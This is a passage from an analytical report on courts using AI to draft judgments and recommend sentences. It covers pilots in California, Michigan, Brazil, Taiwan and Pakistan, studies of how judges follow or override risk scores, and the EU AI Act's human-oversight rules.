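
Little has been published on how well the tool works. Slayton promised a quarterly evaluation, and the court says it holds the tool to the standards it sets for law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and neutral writing. LAist reports that by May 2026 the company had published none of its own tests for bias and accuracy, and neither the company nor the court appears to have published any since. The most useful figures would be how long judges spend reviewing each draft and how often they change the outcome it proposes. If they almost never change it, either the drafts are excellent or the reviews are poor, and only a blind test like the one suggested for Shenzhen would show which.

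Judges as well as lawyers have criticized the pilot. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik, a retired judge of the same court, took the first reports as a sign that computers had begun to replace judges and clerks. Justice Arthur Gilbert also criticized the pilot, and Riff (2026) replied in *No 'Horror' here*, describing the tool as limited support for handling rising caseloads.

### The cases with the largest files

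Riff blames the court's delays partly on a shortage of research attorneys. Karin Schwartz, a judge at another Californian court, describes the same shortage in *Beyond chatbots* (2026). She has about 930 civil cases and a third of one research attorney's time, while a federal trial judge may have 350 cases and several clerks. She expects AI to make this worse, because lawyers and people representing themselves can now produce motions much faster.

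She also insists that a judge's review of AI analysis be genuine, but her own figures show how difficult that would be. A three-hour review in each of 930 cases would take 2,790 hours, well over a working year. Some cases need several rulings and others need none in a given year, but a judge with this caseload would still be under constant pressure to shorten each review.

Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, explained its purpose by recalling that when he was a law clerk, some cases waited almost a year because he couldn't find the five hours he needed to get through the motions. If reading causes the delay, a judge can save those five hours only by leaving some of the reading to the software, and then she can't fully check what it wrote. Klapper says the links let judges verify the output for themselves, but they lead only to the pages the software cited.

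The problem is greatest in long cases. In neighbouring Riverside County, which has a $10,000 agreement to try the tool, seven attorneys use it for research memos in civil and probate cases but not for tentative rulings. When Klapper asked which work caused the most difficulty, the court suggested that, among criminal cases, he focus on those with "the largest paper records", such as death penalty habeas petitions (challenges to the lawfulness of a prisoner's detention) and parole revocation. Software could save the most reading in these cases, but a missed page could also matter most, and a full check would take longest.

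Neither Californian court currently uses Learned Hand in criminal cases, but the Los Angeles contract permits it for two kinds of criminal motion: motions to keep evidence from the jury and motions for relief after a conviction. Hochman calls this his greatest concern. Motions for relief after a conviction can lead a court to change a sentence, though neither kind is an ordinary sentencing hearing.

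A particular worry is that the tool could be used on petitions under the state's Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias. Two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues at a lunch that the tool might one day help with these petitions. According to a judge who was there, it could generate tentative decisions on whether to reject a petition or let it proceed. Slayton and Klapper denied any such plan. The court later confirmed that the contract allows this use but said it had not begun.

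An early error would be especially harmful here because the court appoints a lawyer only if a petition seems to have merit. If the AI wrongly proposed rejecting a petition, the prisoner might have no lawyer to point out the mistake. In a civil case, by contrast, both sides' lawyers would usually read the tentative ruling.

Clio, which sells software to law firms, has bought Learned Hand, according to Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand*. Judges in the pilot will get drafts from a supplier whose other customers may be arguing the motions. Courts that use the tool have a new reason to ask how Clio separates the two businesses, although the purchase doesn't show that the drafts will favour anyone.

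### Michigan's criminal and civil appeals

The Michigan Supreme Court has gone further with the same product. Learned Hand (2025) announced that the court signed a contract in August 2025, after a pilot in which staff compared the tool's work with the court's own on past cases. Such a comparison is a better basis for adoption than a demonstration, though the announcement gave no scores.

The court uses the software to review applications for leave to appeal, which ask the court to hear a case, in both criminal and civil matters. The software doesn't set sentences in Michigan, but it can still affect them, because a prisoner who thinks a sentence is unlawful may need the court's permission to challenge it there.

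Draft-first review is attractive for screening applications because a supreme court refuses most of them, and somebody has to read them all to find the few that matter. The justices will discover a wrong recommendation to take a case when they study it, but if the AI wrongly recommends a refusal and nobody looks further, the case ends, usually with a short standard order that gives an outsider nothing to check. The court could measure the rate of wrong refusal recommendations by having staff read a random sample of the applications the AI rated weak, without seeing its analysis.

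### Brazil's rules for supervised drafting

Brazil has the most detailed national rules for AI drafting, set out in Resolution 615/2025 of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which also contains the ban on predicting reoffending. Judges and their staff may use LLMs to support decisions, but not to decide a case autonomously, without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review. The judge remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it.

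Courts should preferably provide the tools themselves. If a court offers no system tailored to judicial work, a judge may subscribe to a commercial one. She must be trained to use it, and the supplier must not train its models on her data. She must not give it confidential documents unless they are anonymized or the tool protects them adequately.

What a court must do before it uses a system depends on the system's risk class:

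| Risk class | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Predicting reoffending; ranking people by their behaviour to judge their testimony | Forbidden |
| High | Weighing evidence in disputed cases; classifying facts as crimes; concluding how the law applies to particular facts | Allowed with an impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring |
| Low | Summarising documents; finding precedents; drafting supporting text on the judge's instructions | Allowed with registration and periodic review |

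Drafting is low risk only if the judge supervises it and settles the final version, and the text follows her instructions, especially on preliminary questions and on the merits. In the deposit case, a judge who tells the software that the tenant wins because the landlord missed the deadline is using it for low-risk drafting. If she uploads the file and asks who should win, the task is high risk because the software has to determine how the law applies to the facts. Brazil's rules treat the decide-first model more leniently, although the country is often cited as an example of judges reviewing AI drafts.

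The difference matters because judges may not use private or external LLMs for high-risk purposes. A judge with her own chatbot subscription may ask the chatbot to write up her decision but not to propose one. It's less clear how this rule applies to a court's own system that runs on a commercial model.

The resolution's low-risk category for preparatory work on a high-risk task is another weak point. A court could call a draft legal analysis "preparatory" because the judge makes the final decision. The court that builds or buys a system also classifies it, and has a reason to prefer the class with less paperwork. A national committee can overrule the classification, but only its members from the judiciary can vote, not those representing lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society.

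A judge may also use AI in criminal cases, for example to draft the reasons for a prison sentence she has chosen. Software that proposed the sentence from the facts would probably be high risk, and so allowed with the extra controls, provided it didn't predict reoffending.

### Registers, logs and MARIA

Brazilian courts must register every AI system in Sinapses, a national platform for storing, testing and auditing models. They must register low-risk systems before use and high-risk systems before development begins. Sinapses also includes a public summary of the impact assessment for each high-risk system. The council must publish a plain-language list of the systems and their risk classes, and the courts' case-file software must show which models it uses.

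A lawyer can learn that a court has a drafting tool, but not necessarily whether it drafted her client's judgment, because the judge decides whether to mention AI in it. The court's internal system must automatically record the tool's use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

If such a record includes times, an auditor could use it to find a judge who opened and signed forty drafts in an hour, but not to confirm that a judge who kept a draft open for three hours was reading it. For high-risk systems, courts must also record the degree of human supervision behind the results, which is closer to what an auditor needs to know. The national committee's monitoring isn't disciplinary, but the committee can report problems to a body that can act on them.

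The Supreme Court's tool, MARIA, shows how one product can combine both models. The court launched it in December 2024 for three tasks. It drafts the headnote that summarises a ruling, working from the opinion a justice has already written. It also drafts the report that recounts the history of an appeal, and it prepares a first analysis of complaints that another court or authority has defied a Supreme Court ruling. An error in the headnote will probably not change who wins, because the case has already been decided, but the report and the analysis come before the decision. A report that leaves out one of the appellant's arguments could mislead a justice even though it proposes no outcome. Some of the court's appeals are criminal, but none of MARIA's tasks involves choosing a sentence.

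Reliable figures on drafting are harder to find than figures on AI use in general. About half of the judges who responded to a survey the council published in 2024 had used generative AI. That figure includes any use, so the share who let it draft judgments was presumably lower. The automatic records should eventually provide better figures.

The duty to verify is demanding for judges who close about 8.6 cases per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour per case, so they can't spend three hours checking every draft. Repetitive claims take less time to check, and staff can do some of the work. But if a judge's assistant requests the draft, checks it and passes it on, the judge is reviewing the assistant's review, and it becomes hard to believe the resolution's guarantee that the judge personally verifies the draft.

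### Taiwan's drink-driving and fraud cases

In August 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, announced plans for AI software that would draft criminal judgments in two common kinds of case, drink-driving and assisting fraud. Judges would edit the drafts and remain responsible for the verdict and the sentence.

Drink-driving and fraud-assistance cases both produce large numbers of similar judgments, but drink-driving cases are better suited to AI drafting. A drink-driving conviction often depends on a measured alcohol level that the defendant doesn't dispute. In a typical fraud-assistance case, the defendant gave someone access to a bank account, and a gang used it to collect money from victims. The difficult question is whether he knew the account was for fraud or believed he was applying for a job or a loan. A model trained on past judgments, most of them convictions,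 could easily produce a standard paragraph inferring guilty knowledge, and the judge would read it before deciding whether to believe the defendant.

Legal reform groups objected that the Judicial Yuan had not consulted the public enough and that busy judges might adopt the drafts. A draft also needs an account of the facts, and early in a criminal case the fullest one is normally the prosecutor's. If the software rewrites an indictment in the language of a judgment, the defendant has to argue against a text that reads as if he had already lost. The Judicial Yuan postponed its trial of the software and promised to gather more opinions first.

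### Estonia's "robot judge"

Estonia's reputation for going further than any of these courts rests on a mistake. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that the Estonian government was designing a "robot judge" for disputes worth less than €7,000. The software would decide the case, and the losing party could appeal to a human judge. Other publications repeated the story for years, often as if the system already existed.

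In February 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice published a correction titled *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*. The ministry had no project to replace human judges, in small claims or any other cases. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps so that overworked judges would have less routine work.

Estonia does have an electronic procedure for payment orders, which covers undisputed debts and no criminal cases. A creditor files a claim online, and the court sends the debtor a proposal to pay. If the debtor objects in time, the fast procedure ends and the creditor has to pursue the claim another way. Otherwise, the court can issue an enforceable order. Much of this can run on ordinary software with fixed rules, because nobody has to weigh evidence or interpret a disputed contract.

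The tenant in the deposit case would get little from such a procedure, because the landlord would object that she had stained the carpet and a judge would have to hear the dispute. The procedure saves time by removing the cases with nothing to decide, so its speed is poor evidence of what AI drafting could do in disputed cases.

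## Do judges correct the machine? What studies found

Courts that rely on human oversight assume that a judge will notice and correct wrong output. But a judge may accept wrong output, such as a draft that cites an invented precedent, or reject correct output, for example by jailing someone whom a score correctly rates as low risk.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that judges depart from, measures neither failure. Suppose a tool gives two judges 100 recommendations each, and 80 of each 100 are right.

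| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |

The court's statistics would show no difference between Judge A, who caught every error, and Judge B, who caught none and rejected 20 good recommendations.

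To fill in this table for real judges, researchers have to know which recommendations were right. They can roughly check a risk score against later arrests, but they have no way to check a recommended sentence. Studies of sentencing therefore mostly measure how judges respond to the software, not whether they respond well.

Agreement is also a poor measure of influence, because a judge may reach the same view as the software without its help. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) separates the two in a simple model. In each case the judge either follows the recommendation or does what she would have done anyway, which may happen to match it. On those assumptions:

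agreement = J + (1 − J) × m

J is the probability that a judge follows the recommendation whatever her own view, and m is the probability that her own view matches it. If judges agree with a tool in 70% of cases and would have matched it in 60% without seeing it, J is only 25%. If they would have matched it in 70%, the tool has no influence. The model cannot represent anchoring, though, because a judge who moves her sentence halfway towards the recommendation has neither followed it nor kept to her own view.

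### A tick on Virginia's cover sheet

Some of the most detailed evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia's diversion scheme for drug and property offenders with low risk scores. The judge receives a cover sheet with a ticked box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" and is free to ignore the recommendation. For an offender who faces prison, a shorter term in a local jail also counts as diversion.

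Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened after the scheme went statewide in July 2002. They first compared offenders whose scores were just above or below the cutoff. These offenders were nearly identical in age, record and recommended sentence, so the tick probably explained any sudden difference in their treatment. Those who just missed the tick were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

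Judges therefore paid attention to the advice, but they followed it in only 44% of cases where the box was ticked. They would have diverted some of those offenders anyway, since they diverted 16% of offenders without a tick.

The state hoped to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones, before and after the scheme began. They found no overall change in how many eligible offenders judges locked up, or for how long. Judges became more lenient towards people with a tick and harsher towards people without one, although nobody had told them to treat a missing tick as a warning. Reoffending didn't clearly fall, and the main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point.

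A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, by between 50% and 300%. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be imprisoned, and their sentences fell by about 24%. One explanation, which several judges gave Stevenson and Doleac, is that a lenient judge can point to the low score in defence if the offender commits another crime. On this account, judges were using the score as political cover, which differs from both of the two failures but is also not what the state intended.

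### When a departure is a mistake

Virginia's judges departed from the advice most consistently for young offenders. Those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get diversion than older offenders with the same score and recommended sentence. The score counts youth heavily against an offender, adding 13 points for being under 30 but only nine for five or more earlier terms in prison or jail.

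This leniency is an error if the sentence is meant only to protect the public, but not if the judge is treating youth as a mitigating factor, which the score leaves out. Despite the leniency, young offenders' likelihood of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders' after the scheme began. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the advice.

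Judges might also depart from a score because they know something it leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this by building a second risk score with a more complex method, and found that the judges' departures didn't correspond to it. But the second score also used recorded facts, so it would not have reflected that the burglar can no longer climb into houses.

In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges departed in systematic ways that suggest they had other objectives. This describes the judges better than calling them inaccurate, but it reflects less well on the scheme, because a tool designed for one aim will disappoint if its users have several.

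Prosecutors share responsibility for these results. Most convictions follow guilty pleas, often with a sentence that both sides have agreed on. Officials completed the risk worksheet for only about 70% of offenders who seemed eligible, and the commission's staff said officials were more likely to skip it when there was such an agreement.

The tick also lost its influence. The gap in sentences at the cutoff was widest in the first two years and mostly indistinguishable from zero afterwards. The share of recommended offenders who got diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The effects of the training may have faded, or judges may have tried the tool and found it of little use. One judge, asked about risk assessment, compared it to going to psychics. In a survey, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the tool.

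### Unequal departures

Judges who are free to depart from advice may do so more readily for some defendants than for others. Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar at Tulane University, examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a recommendation for an alternative punishment made offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. The recommendations also narrowed the gap between men and women. But judges declined the recommendation more often for Black offenders, who were 6% less likely to get an alternative than similar white offenders and received jail terms averaging a month longer.

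Stevenson and Doleac found a racial gap among offenders who were not recommended for diversion. Judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black offenders in this group than white offenders with similar scores. Among offenders who were recommended for diversion, the study found no significant difference by race in how often judges followed the advice. Statewide, it found no evidence that the scheme had changed racial disparities, but it couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black offenders' sentences. In the courts that responded most to the score, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17% relative to those for white offenders. The two studies disagree about which decisions were unequal, but both suggest that some judges treated white offenders more leniently.

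Ho also compared reoffending among offenders for whom the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration. About 14% reoffended when the judge agreed, compared with 25.7% when the judge chose incarceration. Ho concludes that following the tool's advice reduces reoffending.

The figures don't establish that, because judges chose which low-scoring offenders to lock up. They may have picked the ones who worried them for reasons missing from the worksheet, such as a drug habit that came out at the hearing. If so, the higher rate shows that judges correctly spotted the tool's errors. Incarceration itself might instead have made people reoffend, for example because they lost their jobs, but Stevenson and Doleac's results count against this, at least near the cutoff. Offenders who just missed the tick, and so were more often locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge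 within three years. Ho's figures may therefore support the judges' decisions more than the software's scores.

### Tools that judges ignore

In July 2020 Pennsylvania's courts began using a tool that adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges and eight officials about it. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, which they called "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". An early analysis by the state's sentencing commission found that it had made no difference to sentences.

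The judges had good reasons. An earlier version would have shown them the offender's score and how it compared with other people's. The commission held public consultations and received more than 100 submissions, most of them hostile and many concerned about racial bias. It then removed the most controversial features one by one. The final version has only a small box that reads "Additional Information" if the offender's risk is either low or high, and "NA" if it is typical. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, but the judge can't tell from it whether the risk is low or high.

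Pruss also blames poor communication with judges and counties' differing habits about when to order reports. Even judges who supported risk assessment in general disliked this tool. Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more familiar with such tools than most, so neglect of the tool may be even more common among the rest.

Pennsylvania provides little evidence about how well judges correct a machine, because a judge who never looks at a tool neither accepts its errors nor oversees it. It does show that a court can make a tool safer by removing so much information that the tool is no longer worth consulting.

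The Khazanah Research Institute found that judges in Malaysia's pilot followed the software's recommendation in only a third of cases. SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* reports that in the rest, some judges gave lighter sentences and others gave heavier ones because they thought the suggested sentence would not be a strong enough deterrent.

This figure isn't comparable with Virginia's, where judges followed the advice 44% of the time, so it doesn't show that Malaysian judges were more independent. A Virginia judge could only divert or not, while a Malaysian judge who saw "ten months" could choose nine, eleven or any other lawful term. Exact agreement would therefore be rarer in Malaysia even if the recommendation influenced judges more there. To measure that influence, the courts would have had to hide the recommendation in a random half of cases and compare the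 sentences.

### A randomised trial on bail

Researchers have run a randomised trial for bail, though not for sentencing. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor American bail tool, in 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it the first randomised field trial of risk scores with judges. Judges received the score in some cases but not in others. When they had it, they followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. Error rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases, whether the error was releasing someone who went on to offend or being too strict with someone who didn't. The result was the same for men and women and across races.

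This evidence is stronger than that from the Virginia studies because chance determined which cases came with a score. It also illustrates why we can infer little about the tool's influence from 70% agreement, since judges could agree with it that often without making noticeably better or worse decisions.

The trial found no significant change, but it could have missed a real one. If we assume that the two groups were equal in size and that about 30% of defendants had the outcome in question, a difference of four percentage points in either direction could easily arise by chance. The trial also can't show how a score affects sentencing.

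Older studies are more favourable to the tools but less reliable. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that using risk tools was associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). For a court that used to lock up 50 of every 100 offenders, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean locking up 39. If 30 of every 100 used to reoffend, 0.85 would mean that 27 did. These would be worthwhile gains, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A court that adopts a risk tool often makes other changes at the same time, such as funding drug treatment, and anyone who simply compares results before and after will attribute the effects of all these changes to the tool.

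Angelova and colleagues (2025) come closest to separating right departures from a tool's recommendations from wrong ones. They studied 62 judges who could override a bail tool, and found that some made better decisions than the tool would have. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the tool were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. The sample is small, but it suggests that the quality of human oversight varies a good deal from judge to judge, which would be hidden if a court reported only an average.

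Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this research that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. They think the fading effect in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. That seems right for tools like Virginia's, which judges can ignore without penalty.

### The pull of a number

Experiments on anchoring are less reassuring. Englich and colleagues (2006) asked legal professionals to choose a sentence after seeing an irrelevant number. In one version, which *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes, the participants produced the number themselves by throwing two dice. Even experienced participants chose sentences closer to the number, though they had every reason to know it meant nothing.

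Researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt universities studied 167 American federal magistrate judges and found that anchoring and other biases affected their decisions, according to Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also list research on real court records that is consistent with anchoring, so the effect probably isn't confined to experiments.

These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because moving towards a number thrown on dice is always a mistake. A recommendation based on past cases contains information, so a judge who would have given sixteen months may be right to reconsider when she learns that her colleagues usually give ten. The experiments also use short written cases, while a real file contains other numbers, including the sentences the two sides ask for, that may pull the judge in different directions.

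Judges are also unreliable at reporting what influences them, which is a reason to doubt the trial judge's account in *Loomis*. In a 1975 study of bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges said they weighed many factors, but their decisions seemed to depend almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

Virginia judges may be anchored by one recommendation and indifferent to another on the same cover sheet, which shows both the tick and a recommended range of sentences. Judges stay within the range about 80% of the time, far more often than they follow a tick. The range may anchor them, or it may match what most of them would have chosen anyway. Judges must also explain in writing why they leave the range, but not why they ignore the tick if they stay within the range. Since 2009, legislators have considered compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint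 a judge.

### Prosecutors who see the figure first

In Shanghai, the 206 System can influence a sentence before the case reaches a judge. The system recommends a sentence based on more than 50 facts, including the suspect's employment and whether the victim has forgiven him. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, a post on a Cologne-based research blog, the Chinese legal scholars Wu and Lin describe their fieldwork with the city's prosecutors. They found that prosecutors who saw the recommendation first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts might have justified doing so.

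A prosecutor may also show the prediction to the suspect while negotiating a plea. The suspect then has to decide whether to confess, but his lawyer has no access to the system and often doesn't know that the prosecutor used it. This removes a check that exists in Los Angeles, where a tentative ruling goes to both sides.

Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors proposed with the system's help, compared with 65.6% of those proposed without it. Wu and Lin count this in the system's favour. The proposals may have been closer to what the law required. But judges in Shanghai also have the 206 System, so their agreement may not be an independent check. Prosecutors may also have used the system more in simple cases, where judges would have agreed with them without it. Neither an acceptance rate nor an override rate is enough to tell which explanation is right.

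Wu and Lin's account draws on observation and interviews, not an experiment, so it can't show how many months the anchor added or removed. It should still be taken seriously because these prosecutors had a specific figure on the screen and many cases to get through. Those conditions are closer to most proposed uses of AI in court than a tick on a cover sheet is.

### A language model for 1,559 judges

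The largest experiment with an LLM took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They then divided 1,559 trial judges at random into three groups:

- 1,197 got the assistant and training in how to use it for judicial work;
- 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law;
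- 182 got only the general course.

The specific training greatly increased use of the assistant. Judges who received it logged in about 56 times on average, compared with about 10 for those who had the assistant but took only the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. In a district with the median share (about a fifth of the judges in the analysis), the gain was roughly 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

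Faster work didn't lead to more appeals. The number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell very slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Mehmood and colleagues also had an LLM compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the experiment began. It chose the later one in about 59% of comparisons for the specially trained judges, and 42% for judges without the assistant. This measure needs a check, because an LLM had given high marks to the failed Polish examination papers. The researchers had two Pakistani lawyers assess a sample of the same pairs. The lawyers' combined view matched the LLM's choice 70.6% of the time, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 73%.

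These results are encouraging on speed and writing, but they don't show whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes. The figures on appeals cover only about nine months after the first training. Many appeals take years, so nobody yet knows how many of the faster judgments higher courts will overturn. Losing parties also can't appeal against an omission they don't notice.

Records of what judges typed show that they asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule, in nearly 60% of requests. In about a fifth, they asked the assistant to write or edit something after settling the substance themselves, which fits the decide-first model. In the remaining fifth or so, they handed over more of their own work by asking the assistant to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input. They did this even though the courts had told them to verify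 everything and keep the decision for themselves, so enforcing a rule that judges must decide first will probably take more than training.

### From scores to drafts

Research on risk scores may be a poor guide to how well judges review drafts. A judge can ignore a risk score without doing extra work, but if she rejects a five-page draft, she has to write five pages herself. The conclusion that judges don't rely too much on scores is based on tools that saved them no work, and judges with heavy caseloads have a much stronger reason to accept a draft.

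Errors in a draft are also harder to notice than errors in a risk score. A judge who sees "high risk" next to the name of a frail 70-year-old will be suspicious. Karp and colleagues report that the Polish jury that marked the LLMs' examination papers warned that their "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers. The jurors found the errors, but they were experts whose only task was to look for them, and they already knew the correct analysis of the case.

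The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* attributes the withdrawn rulings in New Jersey and Mississippi to automation bias, but both judges' offices had published the drafts without reviewing them. Skipped review is easier to prevent than a judge reading the whole draft carefully and finding it convincing.

An experiment could measure how often that happens. Researchers would give judges real case files with AI drafts containing planted errors, such as an invented precedent, a misread date or a missing argument. Some drafts would have no errors, to show how often judges make a correct draft worse. Other judges would decide the same cases from the files alone, because judges can also miss an argument when they have no draft. The Pakistani trial was large enough for this but was designed to answer a different question.

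The results would probably differ by type of error. If judges caught nearly every invented precedent but missed most of the omitted arguments, a court could use software to check the citations and have its judges spend that time reading the case file.

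## What rules require beyond a judge's signature

A judge's signature shows who is responsible for a judgment, but not whether she checked it. Some courts and legislatures therefore require further safeguards, which catch different mistakes.

Suppose Adam pleads guilty to burglary, and his judge has about twelve months in mind. Without telling anyone, she pastes the case file into a commercial chatbot and asks for a sentence with reasons. The chatbot proposes eighteen months, and its reasons don't mention that Adam returned the goods. She settles on fifteen months, tidies the text and signs it. The judgment cites only real cases and doesn't mention AI. Adam's lawyer can see that the reasons omit a mitigating factor, but no reader can tell that the chatbot's proposal added three months, and even the judge may not realise it.

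### Sorting uses by risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the passage CEPEJ quotes in its June 2026 report, these systems include those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. Software like Malaysia's would almost certainly count as high-risk. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, makes an exception for "purely ancillary administrative activities" that don't affect justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments.

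The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these categories, and the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts. A system that analyses a case and drafts the judgment is high-risk, and so is one that drafts payment orders for undisputed debts. A tool that only improves the style of a judge's own text is exempt. So is one that compares her finished draft with the file and lists facts she hasn't addressed, provided it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. If Adam's judge had written her own reasons and then used such a tool, it might have flagged the returned goods.

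The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a judge's review doesn't move a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on the system's intended use. Brazil's rules, by contrast, treat drafting as low risk if the judge directs and supervises it. The US National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, uses four levels of risk and Brazil uses three, but who assigns a tool to a level probably matters more than the number of levels.

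The exceptions can also be too broad. In the Commission's examples, software that builds a timeline from the evidence is not high-risk if it draws no conclusions from it. But a timeline of Adam's case that ended with the burglary would leave out the return of the goods, just as a bad draft could.

Risk scores come under different provisions. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) list systems for predicting criminal offences among the practices that the AI Act prohibits, but the Act prohibits only predictions based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The prohibition may well not apply to a probation officer who combines a score with documented facts about the offender.

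CEPEJ's own guidelines, which are advisory, are stricter in cases that could deprive someone of liberty, where they limit generative AI to "technical support functions". That seems to exclude both proposing a prison sentence and drafting the reasons for one. Yet a later paragraph allows AI recommendations that affect liberty if the system explains them and a person fully reviews them. The same paragraph recommends systems that promote alternatives to imprisonment. A tool built to promote one kind of sentence puts pressure on the judge, which other parts of the guidelines are meant to prevent, even if many people would welcome the tool's aim.

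UNESCO issued its guidelines on AI in courts on 3 December 2025, according to IFACCA's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025). Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* mentions that courts increasingly encounter AI-assisted sentencing. It reports general principles, such as human oversight and auditability. These would apply to a sentence recommendation as much as to a draft judgment, but they don't settle whether a court should use either.

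### The postponed European duties

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in courts because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready.

For systems already in use by then, the duties will normally apply only after a significant change in design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the regulation's preamble, this rule applies to each model rather than each copy. If one court starts using a drafting tool in November 2027, another court could apparently install the same model in 2029 and wait until August 2030 to comply. Courts therefore have an incentive to buy early and leave the software unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer.

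### A system that a judge can override

The Act's human-oversight duty, in the current text of *Article 14* on the European Commission's website, is mainly about design. The supplier must provide a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand its capacities and limitations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely;
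- remain aware of automation bias.

These requirements would rule out software that prevented a judge from changing a proposed sentence. They don't ensure that she has time to examine the proposal or that she forms a view before seeing it. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between suppliers and the organisations that use the systems. A supplier can put a warning on the screen but has no control over a judge's caseload, which only the court can reduce.

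Awareness also does little to counter anchoring, as the dice experiment showed. Adam's judge could read a warning about automation bias, take it seriously, and still raise the sentence from twelve months to fifteen.

CEPEJ recommends that developers not design models to be as persuasive as possible. That would help if a supplier were training a model to win judges' approval, but it is hard to apply to ordinary drafting, because a clear, well-organised argument persuades people even when nobody designed it to manipulate them.

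### Testing and approved tools

Article 27 of the Act will require a court to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. CEPEJ recommends introducing generative AI in stages, starting with administrative work and ending with proposed drafts. It suggests pilots in undisputed debts, small claims and similar cases where all the evidence is in documents. Courts should compare results with and without the tool, check decisions for bias, and be able to return to the old system if the new one doesn't improve the service.

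Tests are good at finding recurring faults. If a model often leaves out the return of stolen goods, running it on a few hundred past burglary cases should reveal the problem. Testing the model alone won't show whether a tired judge notices the omission, so the test has to include judges working at their normal speed. Testing also has to continue after adoption, because the supplier may update the model. Such evidence is scarce. In its 2026 report, CEPEJ found that countries had no systematic way of collecting data on the effects of court AI, and no evidence so far that it made justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

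Limiting judges to approved tools lets a court test the software they will use. It also protects confidential files, since the court can forbid the supplier to train models on them. Odisha Plus (2025) quotes UNESCO's guidelines as warning that commercial general-purpose LLMs are "not reliable sources of information" and not adequate for legal analysis. That warning is too broad for the best models available in December 2026, but it still makes sense as a caution against trusting their output unchecked.

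Approving one AI tool doesn't stop a judge from opening another on her phone. CEPEJ calls unauthorised use of public AI tools in courts "shadow AI". A ban makes it riskier for judges, but a good approved tool may reduce it more by giving them less reason to look elsewhere. In CEPEJ's October 2025 survey, 46% of the 33 respondents said that courts in their country used generative AI. Of these, 74% mentioned standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52% mentioned tailored ones. None reported using generative AI to produce numerical estimates of legal outcomes, so European courts appear to rarely use LLMs to recommend prison terms, at least officially.

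### A record of the draft

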